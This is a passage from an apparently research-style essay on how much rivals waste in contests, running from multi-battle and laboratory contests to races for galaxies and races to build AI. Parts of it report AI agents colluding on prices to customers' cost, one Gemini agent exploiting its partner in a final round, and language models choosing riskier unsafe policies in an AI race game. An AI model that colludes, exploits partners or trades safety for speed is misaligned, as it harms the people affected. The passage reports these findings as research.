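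These results depend on each rival making a single choice that it cannot later revise. They also don't apply to all-pay auctions, which Hinnosaar's assumptions exclude. If two equal rivals bid in turn in such an auction, and the second sees the first's bid, the second will outbid anything below the prize's value, V. The first does best to bid either nothing, so that almost nothing is wasted, or V.

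### Contests with several rounds

Many contests consist of a series of battles, and the result of each changes the rivals' stakes in the next. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses such series for two equal rivals. In each battle, a rival's stake is the value of its position after a win minus the value after a loss.

Two rivals fight a best-of-three contest for a prize of 1, and each battle is a Tullock contest with r = 1. If each has won once, the last battle decides who gets the prize. Each then has a stake of 1, spends 0.25 and expects a profit of 0.25.

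When one rival leads by one win to none, winning the next battle gives it the prize, worth 1, while losing takes it to a deciding battle worth 0.25, so its stake is 0.75. The trailing rival can gain only a place in the deciding battle, so its stake is 0.25. By the formula for unequal stakes, they spend 0.19 between them, and the leader wins this battle three times in four. The trailing rival fights less because it probably won't win the prize in the end, which is called the discouragement effect, and the leader can then fight less too.

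The rivals together spend 0.64 on average over the whole contest, including 0.33 in the first battle. They would have spent 0.5 in a single battle.

Deng and colleagues prove that many long contests never come close to using up the whole prize. In a tug-of-war, for example, a rival must win N more battles than its opponent. Such a contest can go on indefinitely, but D stays below a fixed limit that is less than 1, however large N is. Each win raises the leader's stake relative to the trailing rival's, which makes the leader more likely to win the next battle. Once the gap is large enough, the trailing rival almost stops competing, even if the leader still has many battles to win.

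The same holds for a best-of-101 contest, or any other in which only the number of wins matters, so an early win never loses its value.

The result changes if a single loss can erase a lead. Suppose the prize goes to the first rival to win K battles in a row. The trailing rival then always has a reason to fight, and D approaches 1 as K grows.

Deng and colleagues call the general condition transient dominance. It requires that each rival almost certainly passes, before the end, through a position so weak that its remaining prospects are worth almost nothing. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that both rivals pass through such a position, and that each one's prospects there are worth at most 1 per cent of the prize. At the start, neither can expect a profit of more than about 2 per cent of the prize, made up of 1 per cent from the weak position and 1 per cent from the chance of avoiding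 it and winning everything. The two profits add up to at most 4 per cent, so D must be at least 0.96. D cannot come close to 1 unless the condition holds.

Outside events can produce the same pattern. In another of their models, one rival leads over many rounds, and in some rounds a shock, such as a new technology, reopens the competition. The incumbent then stays ahead by winning one battle, while the challenger must win several in a row. Whoever is ahead after the last round takes the prize. The incumbent is very likely to survive any one challenge, but over enough rounds it will almost certainly lose its lead at some point. If the incumbent's advantage is large and there are many rounds, D approaches 1. Deng and colleagues compare this to Kodak, whose long lead in film photography counted for much less once digital cameras arrived.

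### Would an early lead last?

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. Rivals first compete for control of the Earth, using AI and machines that can copy themselves. They then compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If nobody wins control of that either, they compete for the galaxy. Stone's rough guess is that the first stage determines about 70 per cent of the outcome and the second about 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

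If Stone is right, early leads last, and the discouragement effect should keep later spending low. If leads can instead change hands between stages, the rivals have more reason to keep competing. Stone worries less about waste than about one actor seizing control of everyone's future.

The main argument for expecting a lead to last is that growth compounds. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, a post for the research organisation Forethought, considers how the leading country in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. It might do so without attacking anyone if its growth kept accelerating and its technology did not spread. Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the technology would spread fast enough to prevent this. One thought that stopping the spread would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied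 that spies and leaks work at human speed, so a country advancing at 100 times the normal rate would pull away anyway.

Stone makes a similar argument about the Sun. Energy from the first collectors would help build more, and he estimates that the collecting area would grow about 80-fold in four years. A rival that started four years after a $500 million project would need to invest about $40 billion to catch up. He also thinks an early builder might pass its project off as asteroid mining for a time, though he gives this only about a 20 per cent chance.

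Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who posts as kokotajlod, questioned these estimates, asking why Stone expected a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. He calculated that a billion-kilogram industry that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. Stone conceded that his range was a subjective opinion, based partly on an unpublished model. The size of a leader's advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. A one-year head start makes the leader about 4,000 times as large as its follower if industry doubles every month, twice as large if it doubles every year, and only 15 per cent larger if it doubles every five years.

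Kokotajlo agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive but doubted one would arise. He argued that any group with the technology would expand at once, because waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow for a century. If he is right, the rivals would enter the second stage close together, which is when they have the most reason to spend. Stone replied that a weaker economy could overtake a stronger one by putting far more of its resources into space. Another commenter thought building the necessary industry would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme and would be hard to hide.

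Stone also describes how a late starter could overturn a lead. Collectors closer to the Sun can block the light from those farther out, so the builder with the best heat-resistant design might beat the one that started first. A breakthrough in AI or manufacturing could have a similar effect. Governments could also intervene to reduce a company's lead, but they may not want to. The Bennett School (2026), at the University of Cambridge, argues that no American administration has a strong incentive to curb SpaceX, because that would slow the country in its race with China.

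A lead that survived the second stage would probably carry over into the third, since Sandberg finds that the richer group wins a race between the stars. The evidence therefore tends to favour lasting leads, though mainly because of assumptions about growth that nobody has been able to test. Three stages are also too few for the transient dominance result to apply by itself. If a challenger had a 1 per cent chance of taking the lead at each stage, this would happen in only about 3 per cent of cases. For D to come close to 1, rivals would have to overtake each other repeatedly within a stage, for instance with each new generation of AI systems or solar collectors.

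The trailing side could still keep fighting if it had a lot to lose. Deng and colleagues cite a model by Gelder in which a rival that has fallen behind makes a last stand, and may outspend the leader, because the loser faces a severe penalty. A state that expected a rival's Dyson swarm to leave it defenceless would have the same reason to fight on.

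## What people, states and AI agents spend in contests

The models so far assume that rivals calculate correctly and care only about what they win minus what they spend. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers to play small contests, and the volunteers usually spend much more than the models predict. Companies that lobby governments seem to spend far less. There is little direct evidence yet on AI agents.

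### Laboratory contests

*Contests with sequential moves* (2024) describes an experiment with a typical design. Volunteers at a university laboratory played 25 rounds in groups of three. In each round, everyone received 240 points and could invest any whole number of them. A computer then drew one winner per group, and each volunteer's chance of winning equalled their share of the group's investment. The winner received a prize of 240 points, and all three lost what they had invested.

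This is a Tullock contest with r = 1. When all three choose at the same time, each should invest about 53 points, for a total of 160 and a D of 0.67.

People usually spend more than predicted. Roman Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) surveys 30 studies and finds that the median study reported spending 72 per cent above the prediction. At that rate, each volunteer in the design above would invest about 92 points, and the three would spend 275 on a prize of 240, making D 1.15. In some experiments the participants lost money on average. A wider survey by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) also reports overspending in all-pay auctions, mostly when there are more than two bidders.

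The three-player experiment also had volunteers move in turn and see earlier investments. In Hinnosaar's model, this raises total spending because early movers invest heavily and later ones back off, but in the laboratory it lowered spending. Later movers answered large investments with large ones, and early movers learned to avoid making them. This is a reason to doubt that a few rivals moving in sequence would use up nearly the whole prize.

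Live bidding produces a different pattern. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of an auction for 100 points, some against another person and others against a computer program. Bids rose in steps of 5, either player could raise at any time, and both paid their final bids. These rules give players a reason to bid more than the prize is worth. A player who trails by 95 to 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The other player then faces a similar choice.

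In the median pair, the winning bid averaged 50 points. The loser paid too, so a typical pair spent between half the prize and nearly all of it. But in 14.2 per cent of pairs the winning bid averaged more than the prize, and in 3.8 per cent it averaged at least twice the prize. The payment rules may have encouraged these extremes, because a player who finished with a negative balance owed nothing, so anyone far below zero could keep bidding without losing anything more.

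The trap explains only part of the escalation. For the typical participant, slightly more than half of what they added to the price came from raising their own bid while already ahead. A few pairs learned to avoid the waste by taking turns winning at low prices. Where both players were people, both made a profit in 14.9 per cent of pairs.

### Why people overspend

Mistakes are one explanation for overspending. In the three-player experiment, the predicted investment of 53 points is near the bottom of the permitted range, so careless choices tend to raise the average. Someone who picked a number at random would invest 120 points on average. Practice reduces overspending, as expected if mistakes contribute to it. Prices fell over the 30 rounds in every group that Ferraz and Houf studied, but in most experiments some overspending remains at the end.

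Volunteers in contest experiments often spend more when they are given a larger endowment, although in theory the extra money should make no difference once they can afford the predicted amount. A larger endowment makes larger errors possible, and people may also gamble more freely with money that an experimenter has just given them.

People also enjoy winning. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40 per cent of volunteers spent money in a contest for a prize worth nothing. If winning brings a pleasure worth w, a rival competes as if the prize were V + w. For that pleasure alone to explain overspending of 72 per cent, it would have to be worth 173 points in a contest for a prize of 240, which seems too much.

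Finally, people may care about how they do compared with others. Suppose each of n equal rivals subtracts from its own profit a share s of the average profit of the others. Winning is then worth more, because it also keeps the prize from them. The stake rises to V(1 + s/(n − 1)), and in a Tullock contest with r = 1 the dissipation rate becomes

D = (n − 1 + s) / n

When s is 0, this is the usual formula. When s is 1, each rival cares only about beating the average, and D is 1 however many rivals there are. For D to reach 1.15 with three rivals, s would have to be about 1.4, so each rival would have to care more about the others' profits than about its own. Relative standing probably can't explain all of the overspending either, and several causes probably contribute.

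If the pleasure of winning has a fixed value, it would have a negligible effect on D when the prize is a galaxy. But concern for relative standing grows in proportion to the prize, so it would raise D as much for a galaxy as it does for 240 points.

### Why lobbyists spend so little

The Tullock paradox, which goes back to a remark Tullock made in 1972, is that lobbyists spend far less than their prizes are worth. A well-measured example is a tax break the United States Congress passed in 2004, which let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) studied 93 companies that had lobbied for it. The companies spent about $283 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or roughly $220 for every dollar spent.

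That case exaggerates the return on lobbying, because the campaign succeeded. But even if only one such campaign in ten succeeds, the companies spent less than 5 per cent of what they could expect to gain. Lobbying records also leave out some of the effort. Hillman and Long point out that outsiders generally cannot observe the resources used to seek favours, and that winners tend to credit their success to their own hard work and competence.

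One of Tullock's own two explanations is that voters punish open gifts of public money, so politicians have to give favours in roundabout and inefficient ways. In his example, a city runs nearly empty buses because it could not get away with just paying the drivers more. Such favours are worth less to those who seek them, so they lobby less. But low lobbying does not prove low waste, since the city still pays for the buses.

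His other explanation is that each member of a group leaves the lobbying to the others. Any eligible company could use the 2004 tax break, whether or not it had lobbied.

The prize may also be worth less than it looks. A later government can withdraw a favour or reopen the competition for it. And a prize's value to the people seeking it may not rise in proportion to its size. If quadrupling the prize only doubles its value to each rival, while effort still costs the same, then spending in a Tullock contest doubles and D halves. This could explain why volunteers overspend on prizes of a few dollars and companies underspend on prizes of billions.

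The last explanation could apply to contests over galaxies. A rival that would be nearly satisfied with one galaxy would spend a much smaller share of a million galaxies to win them. A rival whose goals require as much matter and energy as possible would not reduce its spending in this way.

Tullock's explanations for low spending on lobbying apply less well to contests in space. Voters on Earth might restrain a government that wanted to race for distant stars, but they would have little control over an AI system or a settlement centuries away. A rival that could keep everything it reached would also have no reason to leave the work to others. Hillman and Long note that dictatorships lack many of the restraints that limit this kind of spending in democracies. Low spending on lobbying is therefore weak evidence that rivals in space would spend little.

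### What military spending can show

States are more like rivals in space, because no world government enforces agreements between them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that governments spent $2.72 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, about 2.5 per cent of world output.

Armies compete for territory, security and influence, not output, so D is not necessarily 0.025. Nobody has a good estimate of what these prizes are worth. D would be 0.5 if force could win or lose things worth 5 per cent of world output each year, and 0.05 if those things were worth half of output.

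The figure also includes some spending unrelated to contests, such as disaster relief and control of the population at home, but leaves out the people and property that wars destroy. A country may also spend little because attack would be too costly or because an ally protects it, and these reasons may not apply in space.

The figure does show that states can live without a common ruler and still put most of their output to other uses. But the share they spend on war can rise very fast. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the United States devoted about 40 per cent of its national income to the Second World War at the peak, and Germany about 70 per cent. Rivals may spend little in most years, then most of what they have once they believe everything is at stake.

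### A race for speed

High-frequency trading is a commercial race in which economists have measured both the prize and some of the costs. When the price of a share index changes in Chicago, only the first trader to react can profit from related shares in New York before prices there catch up. In 2010 the company Spread Networks opened a cable between the two cities that cut a signal's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. The cable cost about $300 million, and microwave links were soon faster.

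Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long such opportunities lasted. As traders became much faster, the median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. Each opportunity still had only one winner, and the average profit from it hardly changed.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) later used records from the London Stock Exchange to study individual races. Races for a large company's shares took place about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won more than 80 per cent of the races. The researchers estimated that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

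That $5 billion is the prize. Trading firms do not publish what they spend on speed, so D is unknown. Posner's method would put the loss at the full $5 billion. The theory of all-pay auctions supports that figure if at least two of the firms are equally good, and a lower one if one firm has a clear lead.

### Language models in contests

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can take part in a contest when an experimenter describes the rules in words. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compare these models with people in strategic games, but none used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. Two experiments come close to such a comparison but had no human players.

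In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Google's Gemini bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent received a share in proportion to its bid and paid what it bid, so the payoffs are those of a Tullock contest with r = 1. With two agents and a prize worth 2, each should bid 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round did not overspend as people do, and settled at about that level, so their bids added up to about half the prize (D = 0.5).

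Other agents played ten rounds with instructions explaining that if both sides cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and spend less. The instructions also advised each agent to match low bids and punish high ones. In one run, the bids soon fell to 0.1 and 0.2 (D = 0.15), and the agents went on to approach the best joint outcome. The experiment shows that they could carry out a truce once someone had explained it. Agents that knew only that the game would last many rounds changed their bids slowly and cautiously.

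The truce failed with more than two agents when each could see only the total of the bids. In a related game, in which the agents chose how much to produce, cooperation broke down when one side gained much more from production than the other. An agent in that game also took advantage of its partner in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

In the other experiment, an all-pay auction, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Learning from Synthetic Labs*) ran five sessions of 15 rounds, each with three bidders based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. In every round each bidder received its own random value for the prize, between 0 and 99 dollars. About 95 per cent of bids were below the bidder's value, and fewer than 1 per cent were above it.

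This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because in an all-pay auction a bidder should usually bid far less than the prize is worth to it. The equilibrium bid in this design is

2v³ / (3 × 99²)

where v is the bidder's value. A bidder with a value of 50 should therefore bid about 8.50 dollars. A bid of 40 would count as low by the first measure and still be nearly five times too high by the second. Shah and colleagues report that many bids were low whatever the bidder's value, but also that bids varied widely.

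Ordinary auctions give a clearer comparison with people. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid what the prize is worth to you. People tend to bid more than that, but in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), four AI models bid less, by an average of 0.5 dollars for Claude, 1.6 for Gemini, 3.3 for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Gemma. When the price rose step by step and bidders chose when to drop out, Gemma's average error fell to 0.3 dollars. The tendency to bid low therefore depends on how the choice is presented, and a stronger model may not have it at all.

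### Tacit collusion

Sellers who compete on price have a problem much like that of rivals in a contest. They would all gain if everyone showed restraint, but each is tempted not to. When sellers keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. This harms customers, but similar restraint in a contest would reduce waste.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should drive prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full record of past prices and set a new price every period often kept prices well above that level. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when playing against copies of themselves. The way a firm deploys a model can therefore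 determine whether its prices are competitive.

Restraint may also depend on meeting the same rival again. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), a simple learning program set prices, and keeping the same rival raised profits by 27 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. The price it settled on rose as much when it could not see its rival's prices, even though it then could not punish a price cut. Two Qwen language models showed a similar effect when they could not see their rival's price. Models from two other families charged high prices with both old and new rivals.

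Communication makes collusion easier. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, reports strong collusion between auction agents in 75 per cent of games for Grok 4, 23 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 per cent for a version of Grok 3. These figures are rough because another language model judged the logs.

All these agents played many rounds for small stakes, and most could see some of what their rivals had done. A race for a galaxy might happen only once, and years or centuries might pass before either side learned what the other had spent. It would then be more like the last round of a repeated game, when the Gemini agent stopped cooperating.

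### Which human causes would AI agents share?

Capable AI systems should make fewer calculation errors. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose 0. People choose about 37 on average, while leading models in one study chose about 18. But some models don't adjust well during play. In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small Qwen models kept up their contributions to a shared fund over ten rounds, while people in the same game gradually cut theirs.

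Fewer mistakes would bring spending closer to the equilibrium, but in an all-pay auction between equal rivals that is still the whole prize.

An AI system has no obvious reason to enjoy winning or to gamble with a generous endowment, but it could pick up such habits from people. Ferraz and Houf trained their computer players on the bids of 206 human pairs, only 28 of which ended with both sides in profit. This data contained too few truces for the programs to learn how to make one. When people played against the programs, both sides profited in only 5.1 per cent of pairs, about a third of the rate between two people.

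People may also behave differently because their opponent is a machine. Telling players that their opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 per cent of the prize, whoever the opponent really was. Telling them that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered the price by 8.8 per cent. Telling them only that it was "an AI" had no clear effect. An AI's reputation for skilled play might therefore discourage human rivals from escalating, though nobody has tested this with high stakes.

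It is harder to tell whether AI agents care about relative standing, because similar behaviour can have different motives. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Some models made very generous offers, but their reasoning was about avoiding rejection.

An AI agent can act on this motive without competitive feelings of its own. A government that wants above all to stay ahead of its rival could give its AI systems that goal, and they would pursue it without the errors that people make. If two equal governments cared only about the gap between them, their AI systems would together spend as much as the prize is worth, even in a Tullock contest with r = 1, where purely self-interested rivals would spend half that.

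## What rivals can spend: present resources, captured resources and risk

The formulas for D assume that rivals can spend as much as they like, up to the value of the prize. A firm that lobbies for a licence worth 100 may be able to do this, because it has other income. Rivals for a distant galaxy can use only the matter and energy they already hold and, later, whatever they capture along the way, because they cannot draw on the galaxy itself before they win it. They can also skip precautions and accept more danger, which uses no resources at the time but may cause everyone to lose the whole prize.

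### One galaxy to spend, one to win

A 2026 discussion on the LessWrong forum page of Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, included a toy model of this problem. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn part of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of everything burnt. If the first burns a and the second burns b, the first ends up with

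(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

The first player gains by burning more until the extra share from one more unit, b / (a + b)², falls to 1. When a and b are equal, this happens when each is 0.25. The players then split the second galaxy and finish with 0.75 each, compared with 1 each if neither had burnt anything.

This is the licence contest again, with D at 0.5. But the players started with a galaxy, so using up resources worth half the prize reduces the total by a quarter.

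The discussion stopped there, but it is easy to extend the model to a prize of any size. Suppose the players hold 1 between them and the prize is g. Each would like to burn g/4 and can afford 0.5, so their budgets are large enough as long as g is at most 2. Up to that point, the share of the total they lose is

(g/2) / (1 + g)

If g is above 2, each burns everything it has, and the share lost is

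1 / (1 + g)

| Prize, as a multiple of joint holdings (g) | D | Share of the total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ of the total |

The loss peaks at one third. The last row would apply to two rivals that share one star and compete for the 10¹⁰ stars that Sandberg counts in the galaxy. They would use up everything they own, which is one ten-billionth of what is at stake.

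More rivals or a more decisive contest would raise the peak share lost, but to no more than a half. If losers forfeit only what they spent, rivals cannot on average spend more than the prize is worth, and they can never spend more than they hold. The share lost is therefore at most the smaller of g and 1, divided by 1 + g. This bound is largest when g is 1, where it equals a half.

In these percentages, a star burnt at home counts the same as a star won elsewhere. But rivals that wrecked the Earth to build probes would lose people and places that no distant star could replace. The model also assumes that burning more always wins a larger share, which is true only as long as more speed or more probes would still help.

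*Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) shows that budget limits can reverse the usual link between decisiveness and waste, so that a lower r leads to more waste than a higher one. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and one rival can spend no more than 0.1, while the other has plenty. In an all-pay auction, the rich rival can win for certain by bidding just over 0.1, so it never bids more than that, and total spending averages about 0.1. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, no bid guarantees a win. The poor rival spends its 0.1, the rich one does best by spending about 0.22, and the total is about 0.32.

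Che and Gale also warn that when bidders have to borrow, their total spending may understate the waste. Borrowing would let one group on Earth spend more than it owns, but lenders can supply only resources that already exist, and everything people on Earth own is a minute fraction of a galaxy.

### Spending what earlier rounds have won

Rivals' budgets grow as they add what they win to what they hold. Suppose two players repeat the contest, and each new prize is as large as their combined holdings, so that g is always 1. If they use up half of each prize competing for it, their combined holdings grow by 50 per cent each round instead of doubling. Each round therefore multiplies their holdings by three-quarters of what the uncontested growth factor would be. After ten rounds, they have 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent, of the uncontested total.

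The rivals finish with about 58 galaxies instead of 1,024. They burn only about 57, and they never reach the other 910 or so because the size of each prize depends on what they have left. If the prizes were fixed at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 galaxies, the rivals would still burn half of each prize but would finish with about half of the uncontested total.

The figure of 5.6 per cent also holds only if rivals play each round as if it were the last. If they know that one more round will follow, each unit a player keeps now makes the next prize one unit larger, and each player gains a quarter of that unit after subtracting what they burn in the next contest. The unit is then worth 1.25 to its owner and 0.25 to the other side. A player who burns a unit loses 1.25, but taking a unit that would have gone to the other side gains only the difference, which is 1. Each player therefore burns 0.2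 galaxies in the first round instead of 0.25.

Players hold back more when more rounds remain, because each unit they burn could have earned more over those rounds. Solving the ten-round game backwards from the last round shows that they keep about 41 per cent of what they would have had without a contest.

Rivals in the multi-battle contests that Deng and colleagues study fight repeatedly over a single prize, whereas each round in the galaxy model brings a new prize and supplies the means to compete for the next one.

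Rivals in a single race out of the solar system therefore cannot burn enough resources to waste most of a very large prize. To waste that much, they would have to repeatedly spend what they capture, and they would waste far more if they ignored what those resources could have earned them later. Rivals might ignore those later earnings if each round had new players who did not care about subsequent rounds.

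### Danger as a bid

A rival with no resources left to use can still compete by taking risks. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. But the decision had the structure of a bid, since the project accepted a small chance of igniting the atmosphere in return for a better chance of getting the bomb first.

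Suppose two rivals choose how much danger to accept. Each one's haste brings a chance, x₁ or x₂, of destroying the prize for both. The dangers add up, so the prize survives with probability 1 − x₁ − x₂. If it survives, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total danger, and the loser gets nothing. With a prize worth 1, the first rival expects

(1 − x₁ − x₂) · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

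The right-hand side is the expected profit in an ordinary Tullock contest with r = 1, with danger in place of money. Each rival therefore accepts a 25 per cent chance of disaster, and the total risk is 50 per cent. With n equal rivals, the same reasoning gives a total risk of

(n − 1) / n

which equals D in that contest.

This formula does not depend on the rivals' holdings. Two rivals that share one star could lose half of the total, on average, by taking risks, even though burning all they have would lose only a ten-billionth of it. In a more decisive contest, the total risk rises to r(n − 1) / (1 + r(n − 1)), so two rivals accept a 75 per cent risk when r is 3, and the risk approaches certainty as r grows.

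Risk is also limited, because rivals can trade only as much safety for speed as the technology allows. If the available shortcuts together add at most 5 percentage points of danger per rival, the total for two rivals can't exceed 10 per cent.

The result also depends on how the dangers combine. The table keeps r at 1 and gives the loser nothing.

| How the dangers combine | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 10 rivals |
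|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Each rival may cause a separate, independent disaster | 56% | 78% | 99.8% |
| Only the winner's danger matters | 33% | 40% | 47% |

### Races to build AI

Most formal work on this kind of bidding concerns the race to build advanced AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to finish first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

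Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose safety level f. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth f · e more than losing, so the cut gains it εfe/μ. The cut also costs it ε/n, which is the added danger multiplied by the team's chance of winning. The two balance when f is μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

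1 − μ / (en)

or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, this equals (n − 1)/n, the same total as when dangers add up. The match is partly a coincidence, since only the winner's carelessness matters here. A larger μ means that skill counts for more than haste. With two teams and full enmity, the risk falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent when μ rises from 1 to 1.5, and to zero when μ reaches 2.

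Information can make this race more dangerous. With full enmity and μ no greater than 1, the risk rises to 1 − μ/(n + 1) whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. Adding one more team would raise the risk by the same amount. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety most if the runner-up is close behind.

In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines the risk. Anyone more careful than that player gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so in any stable outcome where players don't randomise, they are all equally reckless. The player that most wants to win limits how safe such an outcome can be. Maximum recklessness by everyone is always a stable outcome, though there may be safer ones.

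Polborn also finds that two rivals can be the most dangerous number. He sets the value of a catastrophe at −1, of losing at 0 and of winning at π. The pressure to take more risk is then proportional to

(n − 1)π / (n(n + π))

When π is below 1, this pressure is highest for two rivals and falls as more join, because a small increase in danger is less likely to change who wins. When π is above 1, three rivals are under more pressure than two.

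Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different set-up and reach the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the risk.

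Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. A lab that speeds up is more likely to win the market, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

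If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall to 12 per cent. If each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent. The effects of the two causes multiply, so neither has a fixed share of the gap. Gan averages over both orders of removing them and attributes about 65 per cent of the gap to the contest.

Gan took the 75 per cent figure as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. His results therefore suggest that if racing at that speed is so dangerous, even labs that cared only about their own profits would gain a great deal from slowing down together, but they don't show how dangerous AI is.

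### Does greater danger deter a race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a shared disaster does not deter players from deploying a technology first. If a disaster would hit both players equally whoever caused it, the harm counts equally against deploying first and against waiting, so it does not affect the choice. Players then deploy even when they expect the result to be worse than if nobody had built the technology. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region", which grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

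Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may race even when AGI has a negative expected value. In an account published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so they might as well compete and hope to win.

Cancellation requires that one player's restraint makes little difference to the danger. If a rival will soon deploy an equally unsafe system, holding back changes only who wins. But when each player's risk adds to the total danger, a player that takes less risk makes everyone safer, and it has more reason to do so if the disaster would be worse.

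Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race in which restraint does reduce the danger. Two firms can speed up or pause at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study, in which firms respond to current positions. At intermediate levels, racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge are both equilibria. When the danger is high, keeping pace remains an equilibrium and racing does not.

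In the simplest case, the yearly danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Two firms whose capabilities start level with safety knowledge then both prefer pacing to racing if that danger exceeds the profit growth they would lose by slowing down. For example, suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Pacing reduces growth by about 5 percentage points, so both firms prefer it once the danger exceeds about 5 per cent a year. They may still race at intermediate levels of danger if each expects the other to.

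Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a race in which the danger is high compared with profits, so each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If neither can monitor the other well, the race becomes a war of attrition.

So Tan's result fits best when a rival is already close to deployment and nothing the other side does will slow it. It does not hold for every shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits an earlier stage, when both sides can still change course and observe each other.

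### Does safety cost speed?

All these models assume that a rival can gain an advantage by accepting danger. This assumption has some basis in the AI industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

Behaviour in experiments also fits the assumption, though the game imposed the trade-off on the players. In one game, each of two companies advances 1 step if it develops safely, at some cost, or 1.5 steps if it doesn't. The winner then risks a setback, and the risk grows with the number of unsafe choices it made. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading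 language models on the game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. But only the winner faces the danger in this game, so the results are weak evidence of how people or models would treat a disaster that affects everyone.

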